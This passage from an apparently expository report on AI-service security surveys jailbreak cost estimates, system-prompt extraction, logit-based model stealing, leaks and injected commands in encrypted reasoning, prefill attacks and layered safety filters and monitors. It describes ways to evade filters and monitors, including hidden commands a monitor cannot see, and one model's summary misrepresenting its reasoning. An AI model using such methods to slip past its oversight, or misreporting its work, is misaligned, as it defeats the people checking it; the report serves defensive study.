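With 1,000 attacks, r is about 0.3%, because a larger share would probably have produced at least one success. At that rate, an attacker picking candidates at random would try about 330 on average before finding a universal jailbreak, a search the report estimates would cost $14,200.

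Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least this much. That is slightly too strong, because the calculation puts a lower limit on only the average cost. If the share were exactly 0.3%, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding before spending the average amount, and could succeed on the first try.

The limit also depends on the size of the test. Doubling the number of failed attacks would roughly double it without any change to the model. The report gives the same $14,200 for both stronger models in every domain, and for the two weaker models in biology, so the figure cannot show which of them is hardest to break.

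The figure leaves out the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so it isn't a market price. An attacker might spend much more if they had to start from nothing, or much less if they had a better idea. The figure also covers only attacks drawn at random from these building blocks, so it doesn't guarantee safety. The expert's 500 failures add some reassurance, but the expert used the same blocks.

Most importantly, Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query the target and revise the prompt based on its responses, because running such a search for so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. They fixed even the follow-up messages in advance. They acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Their zeros therefore apply to an attacker who works through a list without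 learning from the refusals.

Government investigators had more success at an easier task. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), each service produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. The tests came before the July study, and one plan per service is a much easier target than 75% of the requests in a domain.

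### The gap between attacker and target

An attacker who learns from refusals has to work out what would persuade the target, so the abilities of both should matter. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) studied this by having language models attack each other. The attacking model wrote a prompt, read the answer and tried again, making up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded (ASR@25).

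The researchers tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target. They first fine-tuned the attacking models to remove their safety training, because many would otherwise have refused to take part. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects.

Models with higher scores were better attackers, and their success, averaged over all targets, rose almost in a straight line with their score. They were also harder targets. For most targets, the attack success rate depended on the gap between the two scores:

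logit(ASR) = k × [logit(a) − logit(t)] + b

Here a and t are the attacker's and target's scores as fractions, and logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. The constants k and b vary with the target. A heavily safeguarded model has a lower b, so an attacker needs a bigger advantage to break it.

To forecast how well human red-teamers will do against future models, Panfilov and colleagues used the median values, k = 1.5 and b = −0.7, and assumed that a human would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The formula gives a success rate of 62% against a target that scores 80%, 33% against one that matches the human's score, 14% against one that scores 95%, and 1.3% against one that scores 99%.

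The last step shows how fragile the forecast is. A four-point difference on an exam reduces the predicted success rate tenfold, and near the top of a benchmark, a few flawed questions could account for much of that difference. The score is also only a proxy for the ability to attack or resist. Llama 2 and the smallest Llama 3 target were much more robust than their scores suggested, apparently because of heavy safety training. The researchers left both out of the forecast.

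Newer models are not always harder to attack, either. Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological weaknesses of Grok 4.3, but had at least as many universal jailbreaks in the other four domains. A more capable model may be better at recognising a user's real intent, but it can also understand more disguised requests, as the poetry results for GPT-5 suggest. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how thoroughly the developer has trained the model to refuse.

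The forecast also assumes a human with fixed abilities, but real attackers learn and reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests. They can also get help from a model. Panfilov and colleagues cite work in which the most capable attacking models did as well as experienced human red-teamers, and warn that each stronger open model puts existing services at greater risk. A service that is safe from unaided humans may therefore be vulnerable to a human who has downloaded a strong attacking model.

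### Whether rewording is running out

Fixed combinations of well-known tricks seem to be becoming less effective against the best-defended services. Some researchers have changed their minds as a result. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was until recently fairly pessimistic about effective defences, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Attack success rates on newer models are low but above zero. In late 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions, put the chance that a single attempt would succeed against GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons.

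Success rates may fall because developers have taught their models to recognise a harmful aim in any wording, or because they have trained the models and their filters on published tricks. To tell these apart, researchers would need to invent new manipulations, keep them secret, and test them on the same models and requests as the old ones. If the new manipulations succeed much more often, developers have mostly trained against the published ones. If both succeed equally rarely, and this holds for several rounds of new manipulations, the models have probably learned to recognise harmful aims more generally.

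An adaptive version of FAR.AI's cost estimate would test whether attackers are running out of options in practice. Researchers would give the best available attacking model a fixed budget against each new generation of targets and record the cost of its first universal jailbreak, using the same 75% threshold each time. The attacking model has to improve along with the targets, because otherwise a rising cost would show only that the attacker was outdated. Repeating the test with the separate filters switched off, which only the provider can arrange, would also help. If the cost then fell sharply, rewording would still work on the model itself, and the service's resistance would depend on its filters.

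## Whether hidden prompts, reasoning and model internals stay hidden

Knowing how a service works helps an attacker choose which wordings to try, and providers keep much of that information private. Researchers have nonetheless recovered system prompts, private reasoning and one layer of some commercial models, using only the interfaces that providers offered. These leaks would have ranged from very useful to an attacker to almost useless.

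### System prompts

Many companies treat the system prompt as a trade secret. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI coding agent could extract the system prompts of 41 commercial models through text access alone. The agent had 28 hand-written techniques, half for a single message and half for longer conversations. It favoured techniques that had worked so far but kept trying those it had used least, with up to 20 attempts per model. The researchers report that it succeeded on all 41 models in January 2026, and that 33 of them needed only one direct request.

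That success rate is based on how closely a model's answers matched each other, because few outsiders know the real prompts. An extraction counted as successful if repeated attempts and different techniques produced descriptions with an average similarity in meaning of at least 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. Only Grok gave the actual text of its prompt. About two thirds of the extractions contained little more than the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless, which a model could repeat consistently from its training alone.

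While working on *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green found that GPT and Claude models have no built-in system prompt when developers call them through the API, yet they claim to have one and invent plausible text for it when pressed. Zheng and colleagues reached their 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' APIs, so some of the consistent answers may describe prompts that never existed. Eleven of the models named the wrong company as their developer.

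Real prompts do leak, though often in substance rather than word for word. The evidence is better where the true prompt is available for comparison. The text extracted from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that its developer, xAI, had published. The scores were 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI, two coding assistants with public source code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, printed nearly 7,000 tokens of its own instructions when asked.

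Telling a model to keep its prompt secret helps little. Zheng and colleagues gave four leading models known prompts and measured how closely the extracted text matched them. The average similarity was 0.72 without protection, 0.68 with an instruction not to reveal the prompt, and 0.59 when the prompt also listed known extraction techniques and how to respond to them. On Claude Opus 4.5, the instruction alone made the match slightly closer. Any two prompts for AI assistants will resemble each other to some extent, so a score of 0.72 does not mean that 72% of the prompt was recovered.

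A recovered prompt may help an attacker plan a jailbreak. For example, if it tells the model to give more detail in an educational setting, the attacker can pretend to be a teacher. Zheng and colleagues describe prompt extraction as reconnaissance for such attacks, but their experiments measured how well they recovered prompts, not how much the prompts helped with jailbreaks. Anthropic and xAI have published system prompts, which suggests that their models' safety does not depend on keeping the wording secret.

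The information developers put in a prompt usually matters more than its wording. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security risks, has broadened its advice to reflect this. Its 2026 list replaces the category "System Prompt Leakage" with one that also covers retrieved documents and the descriptions of tools the model can use, according to SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*. Developers should assume that users can discover all of this material.

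SecureFlag gives the example of a support chatbot whose prompt contains the code for premium customers. An attacker who reads the code can pose as a premium customer. If a separate system checks the customer's account before granting anything, the code is useless. A password or access key in the prompt is worse, because whoever extracts it can use it without going back to the model.

### Token probabilities and the last layer

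Providers also do not disclose the size and design of their models. Two papers from March 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), independently showed that ordinary API features revealed some of this information.

Their method relies on the last step of the model's calculation. The earlier layers reduce the text so far to a list of h numbers, g. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary and h columns, to give every token a score, or logit:

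z = Wg

The software then converts the scores into probabilities. In a typical large model, h is far smaller than l. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of 4,096 and 100,000. Since every list of scores is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, all possible lists lie in an h-dimensional space inside the l-dimensional one. If h were 1 and the vocabulary had three tokens, every list of scores would fall on one line in three-dimensional space, whatever the prompt.

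An attacker can therefore find h by collecting the full scores for many prompts. Put n such lists side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, and the corresponding hidden numbers as the columns of a matrix G. Then

Q = WG, so rank(Q) ≤ h

The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. It normally grows with each new prompt until it reaches h. Rounding errors make that point hard to identify, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction.

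An attacker can also recover W from the same data, but only up to multiplication by an invertible h × h matrix A. Replacing W by WA and g by A⁻¹g leaves every score unchanged for any such A, so the attacker cannot tell the two versions apart, however many queries they make.

No commercial API showed the full list of scores, but OpenAI's showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to any token's score. The researchers could reconstruct the full list a few tokens at a time by pushing different tokens into the top five and correcting for the bias.

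With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the value of h, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the sizes but asked them not to publish those for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finlayson and colleagues published their own estimate of h for that model, about 4,096.

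Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from recovering this layer, which is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it holds about 0.4% of the weights. The steps before it are not linear, so the same algebra cannot recover them. An attacker would learn roughly how large the model is, but nothing that obviously makes it easier to jailbreak.

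Google and OpenAI responded by limiting requests that combined token biases with token probabilities, a combination that had made the attack about ten times cheaper. Anthropic's models were not vulnerable because it had never offered token biases, according to the researchers' post on *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

Restricting the use of token biases together with output probabilities did not stop models' scores from leaking. Even without seeing probabilities, an attacker can adjust a token's bias until the model's choice changes, which reveals the differences between scores. Chen (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding in the computer's arithmetic also reveals the absolute scores. Under stated assumptions about that arithmetic, at most 52 queries recover a pair of scores exactly. Chen also extracted the last layer of a small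 model from its token choices alone, and showed that changing the order of the arithmetic suppressed the rounding leak in tests.

Token probabilities can also reveal a model's number format. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, uses only 20 log probabilities to work out that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a less precise format for their scores than GPT-4 had. A hidden prompt affects the probability of every token that follows it, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how an attacker can reconstruct the prompt from these probabilities. Because the output space is low-dimensional, the attacker needs only about h well-chosen probabilities to determine all the rest.

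Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers might prefer to leave this leak unfixed. Each model has a different space of possible outputs, which changes when the provider updates the model, so customers could check which model they are paying for and notice an unannounced change.

### Encrypted reasoning

In May 2026, Green found that the encrypted blocks of reasoning that developers receive in one session also worked in another, even under a different account. This suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic each used one key for all their customers. In one test, a social security number from the first session's reasoning appeared in the second session's answer. Green could not reliably get models to reveal their reasoning. Neither company treated the report as a serious flaw; OpenAI said it could not reproduce the result, and Anthropic saw no security implications.

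That summer, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues turned the flaw into a working attack on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026). Each company had cheaper models that could read the reasoning of more capable ones but had weaker protection against revealing it, so the attacker only had to jailbreak the cheaper model. The attack failed on Claude Fable 5 because no other Claude model in the test could read its reasoning.

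To check the recovered text, the researchers compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three companies, on 120 programming problems per model, according to Panfilov and colleagues' post for the security company Snyk. A loose summary would seldom match so closely, though equal length does not prove that every word was right.

The attack also worked on other people's sessions. Developers often publish records of their AI agents' work, including the encrypted blocks, which the developers cannot read. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions and decoded 315,320 blocks. A judge model found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. About 5% of the sessions leaked something sensitive.

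Those totals overstate what the flaw exposed. Much of the personal information came from benchmark runs in which the agent worked for an invented person. In sessions from real users, the researchers counted 704 sensitive items of all kinds, but 640 of them were also in the visible conversation, where anyone could have read them without decoding anything. The other 64 include the cases that a careful user could not have prevented by editing the visible text. Asking an agent to remove secrets from a session could even cause such a leak, because the model would first list them in its private reasoning.

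Providers mostly avoid training the reasoning itself, so it can also contain harmful material that the answer leaves out. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about how thieves steal certain cars and then give only advice to manufacturers. The answer was harmless, but the decoded reasoning described the weaknesses that thieves exploit. A check on the answer alone can therefore miss harmful content, although this single example does not show how much an attacker would gain, because the weaknesses were already well known.

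An attacker could use the same flaw to plant instructions. In another test, the researchers put an encrypted block containing a hidden command into a new session, and the model treated the block as its own earlier reasoning. It wrote the presentation script the user had asked for, but added code that sent the file to the attacker's server. The attack was harder to catch because neither the user nor a monitor reading the conversation could see the encrypted command.

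The attack did not break the encryption, which let providers confirm that they had produced a block and that nobody had altered it, but not that the block belonged to the current user, conversation or model. The providers have since tightened those checks, and Panfilov and colleagues report that the attack no longer works.

Anthropic also restricts which models can read the reasoning of its newer models. According to the migration guide for Claude Fable 5.1, the model can read reasoning blocks from earlier Claude models, but they cannot read its blocks. If a conversation moves to a model that cannot read a block, the API removes the block first, according to Anthropic's notes on the same release. This prevents an older, less protected model from revealing the reasoning in that block.

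Fixing the checks does not undo the earlier exposure. Panfilov and colleagues advise users to strip reasoning blocks from any session they share, and to assume that any credentials in already published sessions have been stolen. They also recommend that providers retire the old keys. This would make the published blocks permanently unreadable, but it would also stop customers from resuming old sessions.

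Even with perfect checks, an attacker who can jailbreak the model in the original conversation may get it to repeat its earlier reasoning, because the model has to read that reasoning to continue from it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden".

A competitor may not need the exact text of a model's reasoning to copy it. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from questions, answers and, where available, the short summaries that providers show. Panfilov and colleagues report that in one of these experiments, a small model trained on reconstructed reasoning scored 76.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 68.4% for one trained on answers alone. Hiding the reasoning doesn't prevent copying but does make it harder, and OpenAI's finding that exact reasoning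 teaches better than summaries suggests that the added difficulty has some value.

Hiding a model's reasoning also disadvantages honest users, who have to trust the summary. In one decoded example, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a competition problem and stated the answer before doing any work, but the summary described an orderly attempt to solve it.

### Removing features

Unlike hiding a fact, withdrawing a feature still works when attackers know about the feature. For example, anyone can read about prefill, but an attacker who cannot send a prefill cannot force the opening words of an answer.

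In 2026, Kien Do of the security company TrendAI tested 14 variants of a prefill attack, making 420 attempts per model to obtain malicious code or the system prompt. Where the interface accepted the prefill, between 0.5% and 15.7% of attempts succeeded. For three models, the interface rejected every request before it reached the model.

Those three zeros don't measure how well the models themselves would resist the attack. One of the three was Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers who named the attack had reported success rates of up to 77% against it when they could use prefill. The two tests used different requests, but the contrast suggests that the interface provided the protection. That protection disappears if someone runs the same model on software that accepts prefills, as popular programs for running open models do by default.

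A provider also has to block prefills on every route to the model. OpenAI's own API refused them, but Do could send them to GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. An OpenAI engineer had explained the refusal by saying that prefill "gets around some of our policy/safety training".

Do's most successful variants combined the forced opening with invented earlier turns. Many APIs still accept these, so an attacker without prefill can still use that part of the attack. A separate test would be needed to show how well it works on its own.

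Carlini and colleagues warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings could reveal token scores over many queries. The fixed sampling settings that Anthropic requires for Claude Fable 5.2 may therefore also reduce leakage about the model's internals.

Token probabilities have been harder for providers to withhold because developers use them, for instance to judge a model's confidence. In July 2025, *GPT, But Backwards* still listed OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek among the companies whose APIs offered them. Developers have since reported errors when requesting them from OpenAI's reasoning models. Where an API withholds them, attackers cannot directly run a search like the one Lin and colleagues built, which reads the probabilities of unlikely answers. They would first have to reconstruct the probabilities using whatever other controls the API still offers.

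### What a secret is worth

A provider can measure how much protection a secret adds by telling it to half of its testers and having both groups attack the same service with the same budget. If the informed testers do no better, the secret adds no protection against attackers of that skill. If they do much better, the provider needs to know how long the secret is likely to last and how to respond if it leaks.

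Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cryptographic system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A key makes a good secret because its owner can replace it. Once a provider stops accepting a leaked key, the attacker's copy gives no further access. The provider can also change the exact rules of an undisclosed filter, but an attacker may learn the new rules the same way as the old ones.

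A provider can stop further leaks of a model's private reasoning, but it cannot take back reasoning that a competitor has already used for training. Keeping the reasoning secret for a few months may still be worthwhile, because the provider will have released a better model by then. Keeping the size of a model's last layer secret is useful for a similar length of time. In both cases, the provider should estimate how long the information will stay secret and avoid relying on its secrecy for longer.

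Other secrets, including passwords, access codes and other customers' records, should never be in the model's context. The owner of a leaked password can change it, but possibly not before someone has used it, and nobody can change a customer's medical history. A secret can leak even if the model never writes it in an answer. Green put a one-byte secret in an application's instructions and made the length of the model's reasoning depend on it, and the response time alone then revealed the secret. Better encryption cannot fix this, because it does not hide how long the model works.

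### What stays out of reach

None of these attacks recovered a model's full weights. Distillation can produce a similar model, but anyone who wants the original has to break into the company's systems or get help from an insider. A threat model should list that attacker separately, since filters and account checks on the public interface would not stop them.

Attackers also cannot reach data or tools that nobody has connected to the model. A support chatbot that has never had access to payment records can invent a card number but cannot look one up, and a jailbreak cannot make it send an email if it has no means of doing so. But developers can easily underestimate what they have connected. Memory features carry details from one conversation into another, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that this is how some of the 64 items missing from the visible conversations got into the reasoning.

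## How far separate filters close the gap

Safety training leaves much of a model's knowledge in place, and a well-chosen rewording of a request can bring it out. Providers cannot disconnect that knowledge as they could a tool or a database, so they add classifiers, which can block a request or an answer even when the main model would comply. An attacker then needs a prompt that gets past several systems. How much harder that is depends on whether those systems make the same mistakes.

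### How a filter decides

A classifier typically scores how likely a text is to be harmful, and the service blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Input classifiers can block a user's prompt before the model answers, but they have to predict from the prompt alone what the model would write. Output classifiers score the answer as it streams to the user, so they can catch harmful material whatever prompt produced it. Activation-based classifiers, or probes, score the numbers that the main model computes while generating each token.

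Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers from a constitution, a set of written rules about what to allow and block. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making the chemicals that the chemical weapons treaty controls most strictly. A language model then writes many example requests and answers that follow or break the rules, and Anthropic trains the classifier to tell them apart. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, also describes adding altered versions of the examples to make the classifier harder to evade, and large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

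The classifier learns only what the rules and examples cover, and machine-written examples may not resemble what people send. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggests improving the training data with automated attacks and with text closer to real traffic.

The first generation of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers paired an input classifier with an output classifier. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38%. The 4.4% is an average over many attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works well. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that worked across many requests.

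### The second generation

The first generation's two classifiers worked separately. Further testing revealed attacks in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with its prompt. This made the system more robust but took 50% more computing.

Splitting the filter into two stages reduces the compute it needs. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. Because the first stage never refuses anything, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

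The final version uses a probe as the first stage. At each token t, the probe takes the main model's activations, ψₜ, and computes

zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b

W is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. A higher z means the exchange looks more harmful. The system uses a running average of z, so one odd token is unlikely to trigger it. The probe adds very little computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

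Each training example for the probe has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to classify an answer while the model is still writing it. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings because some of them led to harmful answers. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe gave the highest probability of harm.

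About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough on the probe to go to the second stage, a classifier that Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines both scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

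| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (last generation) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

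The saving in computing is large and easy to verify. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computing needed to serve Claude Opus 4's traffic.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the original system's 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the previous-generation system, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and against that baseline the drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of running the filter in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, and it counts every query the filter would have refused, harmful or not.

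The security results are encouraging, but they rest on few high-risk vulnerabilities. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between campaigns, so the attackers did not face identical tasks.

Participants in the reward programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. None had found one for the version with two text classifiers either, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A failed search by people competing for a top reward of $35,000 is therefore weak evidence about attackers with more skill or money.

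### The safety margin

Wherever a provider sets the threshold, some harmless requests will score above it and some harmful ones below. Anthropic sets the threshold low as a safety margin, so the filter misses fewer harmful requests but refuses more legitimate ones.

Most of the requests the filter blocks are harmless, because harmless requests far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter blocks 0.05% of traffic, or 50 requests in 100,000. Even if it catches every dangerous request, 49 of the 50 it blocks are harmless.

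For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use" work, such as developing exploits or testing a client's defences by trying to break in. Security professionals do such dual-use work every day, but a classifier has no good way to check whether the client has authorised it. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk dual use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. It does not intend to block benign work, such as debugging, but the filter sometimes blocks it anyway.

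Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* repeats Anthropic's launch figure that requests fell back to a less capable model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is not comparable with 0.05% of queries, since a session can contain many queries. A business that works mostly on security would see far more fallbacks than average. After outside researchers reported a bypass in June 2026, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that more often flags harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

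SC World reports that Fable 5's cybersecurity filter also works in two stages, with a screen of the model's activations followed by a classifier. Its training data included attacks that Anthropic generated automatically. The model's system card describes breaking these safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company believed that the model could give a malicious user significant help, and it could not yet reliably separate that help from legitimate research. Legitimate research can look like harmful work. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop the blood pressure drug captopril, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The alternative was to delay the release for everyone by weeks or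 months.

In August 2026, Anthropic loosened the filter. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often. People can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, and clinicians get more help with their work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so biologists cannot use Fable 5 for professional research or drug development.

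Raising a filter's threshold lets through more harmless requests and more harmful ones, whereas retraining it to separate the two better can let through more harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. But the 85% figure measures only the benefit to users, and an outsider would need the miss rates before and after the change to know whether it weakened protection.

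### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a service has three filters and each one misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If the same attacks fool all three, the second and third filters add nothing, and 10% get through. The miss rate of each filter is identical in the two cases, so testing the filters one at a time cannot distinguish them.

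For three filters A, B and C, the general rule is

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

A small overlap in what the filters miss removes most of the benefit. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks fool all three, and the remaining misses are independent. About 1.07% of attacks then get through, more than ten times as many as with full independence. Adding a fourth such filter, also fooled by that 1%, would reduce the share only to about 1.01%.

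Attackers also do not pick their attacks at random. Someone who finds an attack in that 1% will use it again and may share it, so it can make up far more than 1% of the attacks the service later receives.

### Why layers look stronger than they are

Multiplying the miss rates of separate filters gives the right combined rate only if the filters fail independently, which is unlikely when they use the same kind of model and the same training data. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the scores of two text classifiers were more alike than those of a text classifier and a probe. Pairing a probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two text classifiers. A provider can therefore make failures less alike by choosing filters that work differently. However, the probe and the text classifier learned from the same distribution of examples, and their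 scores were still correlated.

The multiplication also assumes that attackers cannot tell which layer stopped them. A three-digit lock has 1,000 combinations, but if it clicked at each correct digit, a thief would need at most 30 tries. In *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), ordinary attacks never got past the best set of filters on requests for catastrophic help, but an attack designed for layered defences succeeded on 71% of them when the attacker could see which layer had blocked each attempt. The target was a small open model, so the 71% figure does not carry over to a commercial service. On the other hand, the researchers had let the filters refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most providers could accept. A provider could return the same refusal whichever layer acted, but honest developers would then lose the labels showing which layer blocked a prompt,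 which help them fix it.

Layered defences are also weaker than they look if a small filter cannot interpret a disguised request that the main model can. McKenzie and colleagues expect most providers to use filters smaller than the model they protect, to keep cost and delay down. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests on recorded jailbreaks, a classifier let more attacks through than one about three times its size.

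Probes narrow this resource gap because they use the main model's own computation. Anthropic argues that attackers can trick a model's final output more easily than they can manipulate its internal activations. But McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers got past activation monitors, so probes have weaknesses too.

Even well-designed filters cannot block harmful traffic that bypasses them. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could work as jailbreaks. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a larger lapse, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. The company's biological weapons classifiers had been off for 11 months on 133 million exchanges with contractors. The danger was limited because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the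 public, but testing the classifiers themselves could not have revealed the problem.

### What only shows up across many messages

A filter that checks one exchange at a time cannot detect an attack spread over many. Twenty requests that a systems administrator might make can add up to a break-in, even though each may deserve an answer on its own. Monitoring whole conversations or accounts can detect the pattern. It can also use information that no single message contains, such as how often the user has triggered a filter before.

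Anthropic's *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the whole conversation right after it responds. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look. This takes little computing because the conversation is still in the model's working memory. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest.

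These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count any misuse that both missed. A 1% false alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. That is too many for automatic bans, so the method gives human reviewers a priority score. Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

Self-assessment avoids the resource gap because the assessor is as capable as the model that wrote the answer. But the assessor may share that model's weaknesses, so a jailbreak that leads Claude to treat a harmful request as innocent could also lead it to assess the conversation as innocent.

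Monitoring over time requires stored conversations, but some business customers do not allow the provider to keep them. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic opened for public testing in November. The tool looks for misuse spread across many requests, while the conversation data stays in the customer's own cloud storage.

The published evidence on enforcement consists mainly of individual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and sellers of commercial spyware, and their aims ranged from hacking and fraud to surveillance and biological misuse. These cases show that monitoring catches some serious attackers. But Anthropic chose them because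 they were notable or new, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of misuse it catches or how much an attacker usually gets done before losing an account.

Almost all of these operations used Anthropic's less capable models. The only one to use a Fable or Mythos model was a case of distillation. Stronger filters may have kept attackers away from Fable 5, but the public could use that model for only about two months of the period, and monitoring may have missed some misuse of it.

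Filters and monitoring strengthen each other. If an attacker has a 5% chance of losing the account after each failed attempt, filters that cut the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1% reduce the chance of succeeding before losing the account from about 17% to 2%. The attacker then needs around 50 accounts per success instead of six. This benefit disappears if the provider cannot link new accounts to old ones and the attacker can open them cheaply.

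### The November 2026 release pause

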